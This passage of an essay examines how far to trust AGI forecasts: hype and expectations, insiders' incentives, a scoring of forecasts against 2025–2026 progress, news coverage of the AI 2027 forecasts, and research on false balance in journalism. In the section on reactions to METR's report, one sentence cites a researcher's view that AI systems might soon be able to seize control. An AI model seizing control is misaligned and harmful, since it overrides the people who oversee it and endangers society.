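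The word "AGI" also once had legal force, because reaching AGI would have changed OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft. When reporters asked Brockman in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had this role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use without consequence. He has a point, because a claim that commits the speaker to nothing is weak evidence that the speaker believes it.

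Some investors describe the same process approvingly. *Narrative power in the AI era*, from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, calls story, capability and capital a "self-reinforcing flywheel". Warnings can also reinforce this process, because a technology that might end the world sounds too important for rivals, governments or investors to ignore. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the people most vocal about AGI's threat to human existence have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along.

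Researchers in the "sociology of expectations" study how promises of this kind affect what people do now, whether or not the promises come true. If enough engineers, investors and officials expect a technology, they commit careers, money and laws to it, which makes it more likely to arrive. The sociologist Jens Beckert calls such beliefs "fictional expectations". People can't know the future but still have to make decisions, so they act as if one version of it were real.

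Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype is short-lived. Excitement grows, people rush in before the chance disappears, and disappointment often follows. "Deep hype" relies on promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point. Such promises are almost impossible to check today, so they can attract money and attention for much longer.

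In this account, uncertainty helps the people making the promise. Nobody is sure what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will come, what it will be worth, or how it would affect governments, economies, international relations or human survival. Scenarios, prototypes and metaphors, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", fill these gaps, and people take them seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. Vagueness also protects the promise from failure. If a technology could do almost anything, the people promoting it can move on to another use when one disappoints. Insulin has one narrow purpose, so a failure would be obvious and hard to recover from.

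Altman's remark that AGI went "whooshing by" fits this description well, but Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 does not, because anyone could check it in January 2026. The paper is theoretical and analyses selected statements by people promoting AGI, so it can explain how a promise works but not how often such promises come true. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI's technical feasibility is in serious doubt. A reader who thinks AGI is feasible could accept the whole account of how expectations attract money and still conclude that the money will help make the forecasts accurate.

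### What insiders can see

Fried reported that OpenAI tested Astra before outsiders could try it, and slowed its release because of the hacking abilities it might have. Anyone forecasting AI's abilities from public models that summer had older evidence than OpenAI's managers did.

The AI Futures Project argues that insiders' expectations should be taken seriously. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate software engineering by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen by then, so the fact that some of them do expect it is some evidence that it will. The group gives this only a little weight, since many other researchers expect it to take longer.

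How much it should count depends on what the insider would have said otherwise. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years. If AGI really is that close, a company leader will almost certainly say so, perhaps with 90% probability. If it isn't, the need for money, or honest over-optimism, might still lead the leader to say so 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who hears the leader predict AGI within five years should raise the estimate to

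0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

So the leader's interest makes the forecast much less informative, but the forecast would be worthless only if the leader were equally likely to say "five years" whatever the truth. With the same numbers, a forecast that goes against the leader's interest is more informative than one that serves it. If the leader says that AGI is more than five years away, the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 6%. By this reasoning, Hassabis's "another decade" deserves more attention than another executive's "next year", although he was also speaking for a company that sells AI.

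In August 2026, Altman admitted that he had overestimated how fast AI would change the world, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to shake up the software industry quickly. Three years later, he thought companies and people change their habits more slowly than he had expected. He said that he himself has OpenAI's software agent but still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list, as he has for twenty years.

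An executive can learn from an unreleased model what AI will soon be able to do, but much less about how quickly hospitals will buy it or office workers will trust it. An economist may know more about those questions. Insiders can also confuse forecasts with plans. Altman's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is an internal target, as TechCentral.ie noted, and managers set targets partly to make people work towards them.

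Inside information does not always favour the optimists either. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI handles the work their own staff give it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in these data with the length that popular forecasts imply. The task lengths based on METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those based on the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times either company's figure. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than the tasks in benchmarks. Yet METR's study of Anthropic, published the same autumn, convinced several forecasters that AI was speeding up research faster than they had thought. Both findings could be right, because an AI that can handle only short tasks on its own might still save a skilled researcher a lot of time.

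### Sceptics and forecasters have interests too

Gary Marcus has argued for a quarter of a century that neural networks need to work together with explicit rules, so AGI built without them would count against much of his work. Academics in general have had reasons to avoid bold predictions. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that during the AI winter of the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". A professor may look more foolish for wrongly predicting AGI than for wrongly doubting it, because many others share the doubt.

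Independent forecasters want people to listen to them, and some also want particular policies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Early dates make such a proposal seem more urgent. But the group had published later dates that January, even though they did not help its cause.

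Employees' motives are hard to judge too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 people at frontier AI companies called for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development. People who only wanted to sell AI quickly would be unlikely to ask for this, though the AI Now Institute could reply that warnings also advertise the product.

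People with an interest in a claim can still be right. The idea that AI will soon improve itself and far surpass humans suits the companies very well, but Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would be wrong to dismiss it as the work of charlatans. He notes that many well-informed people take it seriously, including AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records. Their seriousness doesn't make them right, but sceptics have to answer their reasons as well as point out the companies' financial interest.

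### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In October 2026 Todd checked several groups' predictions against about 18 months of progress. He had joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers with those of experts, superforecasters and the public. He also used a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
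|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in all three LEAP groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
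| Share of work tasks people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he said, it would have worked pretty well to assume that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

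The revenue figures don't fit well with the argument that company leaders are exaggerating out of self-interest. If they had persuaded everyone to expect too much, we would expect forecasters to have overestimated revenue, but the superforecasters underestimated it. Even *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026 for the leading companies, is the only one he thinks may have been too high.

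Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who correctly predicted the progress. Marcus, whose ties to industry were weaker, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and since he didn't know whether this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise over time. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. Someone who saw the score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two-point gain from 10% will forecast 12%, when the trend implies 20%.

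Other independent forecasters made similar errors. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could manage tasks of about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. She cautioned that the 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a plausible range of about 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

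### How far to trust the scores

Todd had already taken a side in the debate he was judging, and he covered a period when progress sped up. In any such period, the people who predicted the earliest dates will look best, whether they had good reasons or always expect rapid progress, so a slowdown could reverse the ranking.

The company leaders' result is the hardest to compare with the others. Panel members answered fixed questions with numbers, while executives choose what to predict and how to word it, so the scorer has to decide which remarks count and what they meant. Todd's rule of thumb works better for months than for years. Applied to Amodei's "two to three years" from early 2025, it gives a range from early 2027 to early 2034.

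How accurate forecasters look also depends heavily on which questions they were asked. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the length of software tasks all measure maths or programming. One improvement in reasoning can raise all three, so they are closer to one test than to three. On questions about the wider economy, most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. An older analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar split on Metaculus, where people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

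Forecasters have not always underestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a hacking test, forecasters were 20 points too low. Todd's low forecast was also for FrontierMath, so how accurate forecasters appear depends partly on whose forecasts are checked. Still, most of the survey's errors were underestimates, as Todd describes.

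The AI Forecast Ledger gives the leaders much worse marks. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions and counted one as a hit. Three of the four misses came from company leaders:

- Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by then
- Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The correct forecast, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

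The two scorers disagree partly because they treat late predictions differently. The Ledger marks a prediction as missed once its deadline passes, even if it comes true a few months later, while Todd asks how late it was. The Ledger also picks "the loudest public predictions", which are often extreme. Its method is more useful for deciding whether to believe an executive's exact date, while Todd's is more useful for judging whether AI is heading where executives say it is.

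### Older failures

Sceptics often point out that AI's pioneers were wrong in the same way. In 1965 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, of MIT, as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

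Simon and Minsky were professors who weren't raising billions for a start-up, so money can't be the only reason that people who build AI expect too much of it. Simon had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic, and he assumed that programs would soon manage other kinds of thinking. His mistake is a warning to anyone who takes the mathematical results of 2026 as proof that AI will soon manage everything else. Simon's program did little besides prove theorems, though, while today's models already write, program and hold conversations too, so the analogy is imperfect.

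Geoffrey Hinton's best-known miss came in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still had too few. These figures show that his advice was bad, but they don't measure how well software reads scans, which is what he predicted. Hospitals can use better software and still hire more radiologists, for instance because they are taking more scans. Like Altman after GPT-4, Hinton seems to have assumed that jobs would change as soon as the technology did.

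Lists of failed predictions are biased too, because they favour forecasts that expected progress too soon. A confident date that passes without result makes a good story, and writers have repeated Simon's and Minsky's for decades. Forecasts that expected progress too late embarrass people less. The researchers' 2054 date for a major mathematical problem will probably never become as famous, although it was 28 years too late.

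### One forecast in the news

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved several times in 20 months, and news outlets reported some of the changes much more prominently than others.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors' modal (single most likely) year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were later. They added a note saying so to the scenario's website in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". A mode and a median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

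Around the new year the group published a new forecasting model with later dates. Many other people had also lengthened their timelines in the second half of 2025, as Wiblin describes. A Guardian story, published in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying that a leading expert, Daniel Kokotajlo, had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), published on 7 January, included the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". The trade site TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

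The coverage treated several people's forecasts as one man's. According to the group's next update, Kokotajlo's previous median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. "Early 2030s" therefore described Lifland's forecast fairly, but the headlines named Kokotajlo.

In February the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed on quantitative measures. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the speed, those stages would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave later dates because they expected growth in computing power to slow. By July, new data suggested that the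 speed was closer to 75% of the scenario's.

In April the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Lifland's median for an automated coder moved to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount. The main reason was METR's data, in which the length of software task that AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months. Lifland and Kokotajlo had previously assumed five and a half months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also added forecasting methods that relied less on METR's benchmark, such as measuring how much AI was speeding up programmers.

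On 12 October the website Auton AI News published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), which opened by saying that Kokotajlo had helped give AGI a deadline and "Now he's moved it". The article did say that he had revised his forecast in January, but he had since moved it earlier twice. It also called 2027 his original median, when it was his mode. The January stories had given the 2034 date in its headline for superintelligence, not AGI.

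Much of the other evidence in the article was old too. To support the idea of a general retreat, Voss cited a 2024 comment by François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, a remark by Marcus from January 2025, the AAAI survey of March 2025, and a prediction from December 2025 that progress would stall. Each source may have been worth quoting, but none reflected opinion after December 2025.

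The group made its largest change four weeks later, on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. One of the group's methods pointed to early 2027, and most of the others gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in their assumptions. Extending AI companies' own reports of how much AI helped their staff gave mid-2028. The group warned that staff might be overrating this help, and that its own work, which it had published quickly, might contain mistakes.

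They were not alone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other people's reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to seize control within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The AI Futures Project's November post also called for an industry-wide pause, so a reporter covering its new dates was also covering a campaign. Reporters covering the executives had a similar problem, because the executives had products to sell. But the AI Futures Project had published its reasoning and its previous numbers, so a reporter could check how far and in which direction its forecast had moved before writing the headline.

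## Does quoting both sides inform readers or mislead them?

Reporters can't check an AGI forecast before their deadline, so they usually quote the person who made it and then someone who disagrees. Barfield used this format in *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, a March 2025 story for the news agency AFP. He began with leaders of major AI companies, who were predicting that machines would soon outstrip humans, and contrasted them with "many researchers in the field", who saw the claims as marketing. Fortune ran the same text on 28 March under a different headline, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025).

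| Person | How the story describes him | What he says | Date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI chief | Systems that "start to point to AGI" are coming into view | None |
| Dario Amodei | Of Anthropic | It could come as early as 2026 | 2026 at the earliest |
| Yann LeCun | Meta's chief AI scientist | Just scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI | None |
| Kristian Kersting | Leading researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt | Companies gain from sounding alarmed, and machines will take a long time to match human intelligence, "if ever" | None |
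| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Winners of major scientific prizes | Powerful AI is dangerous | None |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Director of an AI programme at Cambridge | AGI deserves planning even if it comes much later than the companies expect | None |

The people in the story don't fit its two camps very well. LeCun, the first sceptic in the story, worked for Meta, a much larger firm than OpenAI or Anthropic. He was also a professor at New York University, but the story gives only his company title. Hinton and Bengio made their names as academics, and Barfield had to mention them as exceptions. To support the claim that many researchers see marketing spin, Barfield quoted only one of them, Kersting, who said the companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". Barfield also cited the AAAI survey discussed earlier, but that survey was about whether current methods would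 lead to AGI, which has no bearing on the companies' motives.

The only date in the story is Amodei's, and it is the early end of a range. Kersting's "long time" could mean twenty years or two hundred. Nobody in the story predicts AGI in about fifteen or twenty-five years, although many of the researchers in the surveys do. Barfield quoted no independent forecasters, economists or company staff below the top level.

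Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that firms and academics seem so far apart because people who are very optimistic about today's methods are more likely to take jobs at the companies pursuing them. If he is right, a reporter who quotes one person from each group will find a clash even if opinion across the field varies gradually from one view to the other.

### Where the idea of false balance comes from

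In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, the journalism professor Sharon Dunwoody explained that reporters quote both sides because they seldom have the time or training to work out which of two experts is right. Quoting both accurately lets them do honest work without deciding. They mean to tell readers that the truth is somewhere in the story. But when researchers recorded people's reactions to balanced stories, readers took the stories to mean that "no one knows what's true".

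Critics call quoting both sides false balance when one side has much stronger support. The best-known example is climate change. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled every sixth news story about global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Of these 636 stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

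About 53% of the 340 articles gave similar space to two views: that people were partly responsible for the warming, and that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and another 6% presented only the human contribution. They used "bias" to mean a gap between news coverage and scientific opinion, whatever the reporters' politics.

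The blog Inkstain raised two objections to Boykoff and Boykoff's study. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) pointed out that repeated surveys had found the American public accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, despite all the balanced coverage. Inkstain (2008) added that the study had confused scientific findings with what people should do about them. Boykoff and Boykoff had also counted stories as balanced if they gave room to both compulsory and voluntary measures against warming, and treated immediate, mandatory action as the scientific consensus. But scientists can't determine whether such action is right by measuring temperatures, because the answer also depends on costs and on what people value.

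The second objection doesn't affect the 53% figure, which concerns only the cause of the warming, and Inkstain accepted that false balance was a real problem. The objection also applies to AGI stories. Barfield's two camps disagree about whether AGI is near, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's point was about whether to plan for it. Readers could accept both the sceptics' forecast and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice, just as they could accept both Metz's article and Roose's, but a story about two camps makes that hard to see.

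The first objection is harder to assess. A person can believe that the planet is warming and still underestimate how many scientists agree. Counting articles can't show whether balanced stories cause this mistake, so psychologists have run experiments to find out.

### Two comments against a full count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed every participant exactly how expert opinion was divided, and also gave some of them two opposing comments. If people reason well, the comments should make almost no difference.

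In three of his experiments, Americans recruited online estimated the overall scores that a review website had given ten unnamed films. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and had been divided about the other five. All the participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. One group saw only these counts, while another also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative, labelled as such. These lines give little information about a film's overall score, because even a film with forty good reviews and two bad ones has a most negative review.

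Participants who read the opposed lines still distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The table shows the size of this effect in standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | 184 | 0.29 |
| Second | 275 | 0.35 |
| Third, in which participants also had to rate each line they read | 281 | 0.59 |

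In the third experiment, participants who read the opposed lines rated the good films 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 89 among those who saw only the counts. Both groups rated the mediocre films about 54. The effect may have been larger here because participants had to pay attention to the lines. Koehler suggests that it could be larger still in ordinary news, where readers tend to notice a quotation more than a sentence about what most experts think.

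The opposed lines also made the critics as a whole seem more divided. Participants who had read them rated the critics' agreement at 2.5 on average, compared with 3.6 among those who had seen only the counts. A third group, who had read lines from two typical reviews, gave an average rating of 4.5. The choice of two quotations can therefore make experts look more divided or more united than the same counts do alone.

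The fourth experiment was closer to news. Koehler used a University of Chicago panel of prominent economists who regularly say whether they agree with statements about policy. Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw one of four statements, with the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About half the participants also read one comment from each side.

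The comments made little difference on the issues that divided the economists. On the other two, participants who read the comments thought there was less agreement among the economists than participants who saw only the percentages did. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. This happened even though one dissenter, who objected to letting taxis charge more at busy times, conceded that the policy was probably a good one.

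Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement participants perceived. The order of the comments did affect one answer. Participants rated the case for basing policy on expert opinion at 3.25 out of 5 when the economist who agreed with the statement came first, and 2.87 when the dissenter came first.

Koehler offered four possible explanations:

- People don't allow enough for how the writer chose the comments. In an earlier experiment, people who saw an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of guards in general, although they knew the researchers had picked him for his cruelty.
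- Two opposed comments lead people to picture the experts as two groups, and their estimates then drift towards an even split.
- Noticing a conflict makes people feel unsure in general, and they take this for uncertainty among the experts.
- The comments cancel each other out, and this useless information dilutes the effect of the useful numbers.

He thought the last explanation less likely, because two typical comments should also be useless but did not do the same harm. This evidence is fairly weak, since the results for typical comments fell between those for the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. He did not test the first three explanations against one another. If the second explanation is right, Barfield's headline could start the process before readers reach any quotations, because it already divides everyone into firms and researchers.

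These effects were small, among people who earned 25 cents for about five minutes' work, and probably few of them had strong feelings about unnamed films or taxi fares. But Koehler's participants saw the exact distribution of expert opinion, which newspaper readers almost never see.

### How balance can leave even careful readers ignorant

Koehler's participants misjudged information that they had. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, showed that balanced reporting can leave readers ignorant even if they reason perfectly. Shapiro, an economist, built a mathematical model in which a reader wants to know whether something is true and begins with no idea, at 50%. With numbers filled in, it works like this:

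1. There is an 80% chance that all the experts agree and are right, and a 20% chance that they are evenly split.
2. Two interest groups want the reader to believe opposite answers. Each can pay an expert to speak for it, but this costs more when every other expert disagrees, because the expert's reputation suffers.
3. A journalist asks one expert at random, and then calls the interest group on the other side for a reply.
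4. If that group has an expert, the journalist reports both opinions without indicating which came from the random expert. Otherwise she reports only the first.
5. The reader, who understands how all this works, decides what to believe.

A randomly chosen expert is right whenever the experts agree and half the time when they are split, so the chance that the expert is right is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. What the reader learns then depends on when the interest groups pay for experts. In the last column of the table, a reader who always knew the truth would score 0, and one whose estimate always stayed at 50% would score 0.25.

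| When interest groups supply an expert | What the reader sees | What the reader believes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | One expert | 90% that this expert is right | 0.09 |
| Only when experts are split | One expert if they agree, two if they are split | Certain if there is one, 50% if there are two | 0.05 |
| Always | Two opposed experts | 50% | 0.25 |

If both groups always supply an expert, every story has two sides, and readers learn nothing from it about whether experts are split. But asking for a reply can help when dissenters speak up only if experts really are split. Readers can then infer whether there is a split from whether the story has two sides, which leaves them better off than hearing from a single random expert.

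The worst outcome arises because an unopposed expert is so convincing. A group whose position every expert rejects can lower the reader's confidence that it is wrong from 90% to 50% by finding one person to reply. If enough money depends on the reader's opinion, the group will pay someone to do it, and so will its rival when the positions are reversed. The incentive to make a question look disputed is greatest where science is most likely to give a clear answer. If the chance of unanimity were 20% instead of 80%, a random expert would be right only 60% of the time, and a reply would gain the losing side just 10 points.

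Shapiro supports the model with historical examples. A plan leaked in 1998, written by a representative of the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry body, proposed recruiting and training five independent scientists to talk to the media about climate change. Until 1979, the New York Times routinely quoted the tobacco industry as the other side in its coverage of the link between smoking and cancer. Shapiro also found that Americans who read a newspaper every day were 18 percentage points more likely than others to know which party controlled the House of Representatives, but only slightly more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern fits the model but doesn't prove it, since people who choose to read newspapers differ from others in many ways.

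Reporters might keep quoting both sides even if they knew all this. In the model, a journalist with an agenda skips the reply when the first expert agrees with her, so a reporter can look impartial by asking for one every time. According to the published version, *Special interests and the media* (Shapiro 2016), readers can remain uninformed even if the journalist knows the truth, and they learn more if she discloses which side she favours. By this reasoning, listeners who know that Ezra Klein expects AGI soon would learn more if he reported a serious objection to his view than if the objection came from a reporter who would quote an objector whatever the evidence.

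### What carries over to AGI

In Shapiro's model, the disinterested expert speaks first and the interested party replies. Stories about AGI often reverse this order. Altman and Amodei don't need to plant an expert in the news, because whatever they say about AGI is news. In Barfield's story, the reply came partly from Kersting, a university researcher. If Barfield had left him out for fear of false balance, the story would have included less independent criticism of the companies' claims. Giving the reply less room, the usual remedy for false balance in climate coverage, could therefore make some AGI stories worse.

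Experts are also more divided on AGI than on climate change. Around 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, while expert forecasts for AGI are spread over decades. In Shapiro's terms the AGI experts are split, so a story that reports a split is accurate, but it can still mislead readers if it misdescribes how the experts are divided.

That is likely when experts are forecasting a date. Suppose a reporter asked a hundred researchers for the year by which they see even odds of AGI. Ten name a year before 2032, ten say after 2100 or never, and the other eighty fall in between. No two quotations can represent that spread. A story that quotes one researcher from each end leaves out the views of the eighty in between. Quoting two people from the middle would hide the extremes, and readers might think the field largely agreed, much as Koehler's participants did after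 reading two typical reviews.

The third difference is that AGI forecasts are about the future, whereas climate scientists have already measured warming, so their agreement is good evidence about what has happened. The forecasts checked so far suggest that most AI researchers expected slower progress than occurred. The majority view is therefore a weaker guide to AGI than to climate change, and reporters have less reason to dismiss a minority.

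Leaving out a minority can also hide a risk. Suppose that one expert in ten gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, and the other nine give it 2%. A reader could get three very different impressions from these opinions:

| How a story treats the minority | Chance of AGI by 2030 that readers might infer |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 2% |
| Counts every expert equally | 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 2% ≈ 11% |
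| Gives each side equal room | (90% + 2%) ÷ 2 = 46% |

Giving both sides equal room makes the chance look about four times as high as the average of all ten experts, and leaving out the one who disagrees makes it look about a fifth as high. The second mistake could do more harm, because a government might reasonably do little about a 2% chance and a good deal about an 11% one. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point when he said that people would put some time into planning for a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. The 11% average in the middle row depends on the assumption that all ten experts are equally good forecasters. If the one who disagrees has the best record, 11% is too low.

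One could object that this argument would get any alarming prediction into the newspaper, and coverage makes a claim seem more important. Dunwoody described a study of a leading medical journal in which papers covered by the New York Times later received almost 75% more citations than similar papers it had ignored. If a mention in the Times can influence specialists, it can probably make a fringe forecast look respectable to everyone else. That is a good reason to ask what a minority bases its forecast on and how its earlier forecasts turned out, but not to exclude a prediction just because it is alarming or unpopular among experts.

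As an example of how a reporter can handle such a case, Dunwoody cited an article Richard Kerr wrote for the journal *Science* in October 2005. It was about the possibility that melting ice would shut down the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, which could drastically chill Europe. Some scientists thought a shutdown should remain a major concern. Kerr reported their view but didn't give it equal weight, making clear that most of the experts considered a slowdown more likely than a collapse. Like reporters on AGI, he was writing about an uncertain and possibly catastrophic future event.

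### Do the remedies work?

Dunwoody called this approach weight-of-evidence reporting. Reporters still quote conflicting views, but they also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, and tell readers. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of telling readers this in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, and found that it can reduce the uncertainty readers feel when a story sets a weak claim against a strong one.

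Later experiments on climate change had similar results. In three of them, described by Imundo (2021), people who had read a contrarian's view thought there was less agreement among experts, even if they had also read the consensus view. It made no difference whether the contrarian was an expert. Reminding participants of the consensus reduced the weight they gave to the contrarians, according to Northwestern University (2022), where one of the researchers worked.

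Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured how much such reminders can change people's views. They divided 714 Americans into five groups and asked them to estimate the level of agreement among climate scientists. Four groups first read a mock news article that gave mainstream and contrarian scientists equal voice. Before the article, some of these groups read a statement that 97% of climate scientists agree, a warning about how staged debates can mislead the public, or both. The warning used the tobacco industry as its example.

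| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| The article | 63.5% |
| The warning, then the article | 70.0% |
| The 97% statement, then the article | 86.1% |
| The statement and the warning, then the article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate by about five points, a barely statistically significant difference. The warning offset this drop, and the 97% statement raised estimates far above those of people who had read nothing. That increase is unsurprising, because participants who read the statement had just seen the answer to the question. The article had no statistically significant effect on participants' own acceptance that humans are warming the planet or on their support for climate policies.

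Koehler's results are compatible with these because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who had the exact numbers and the comments with people who had only the numbers, and found that the comments still had an effect. Cook and colleagues compared readers of a balanced article who had seen the 97% figure with readers who had not. A statement about the weight of evidence can therefore help a great deal without completely undoing the effect of two opposed quotations.

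Editors might prefer to show the weight of opinion by how many people they invite or quote from each side. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this "outnumbering" in three experiments with 887 participants, nearly all of them students at German universities. The participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate with either three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, or five supporters and one opponent.

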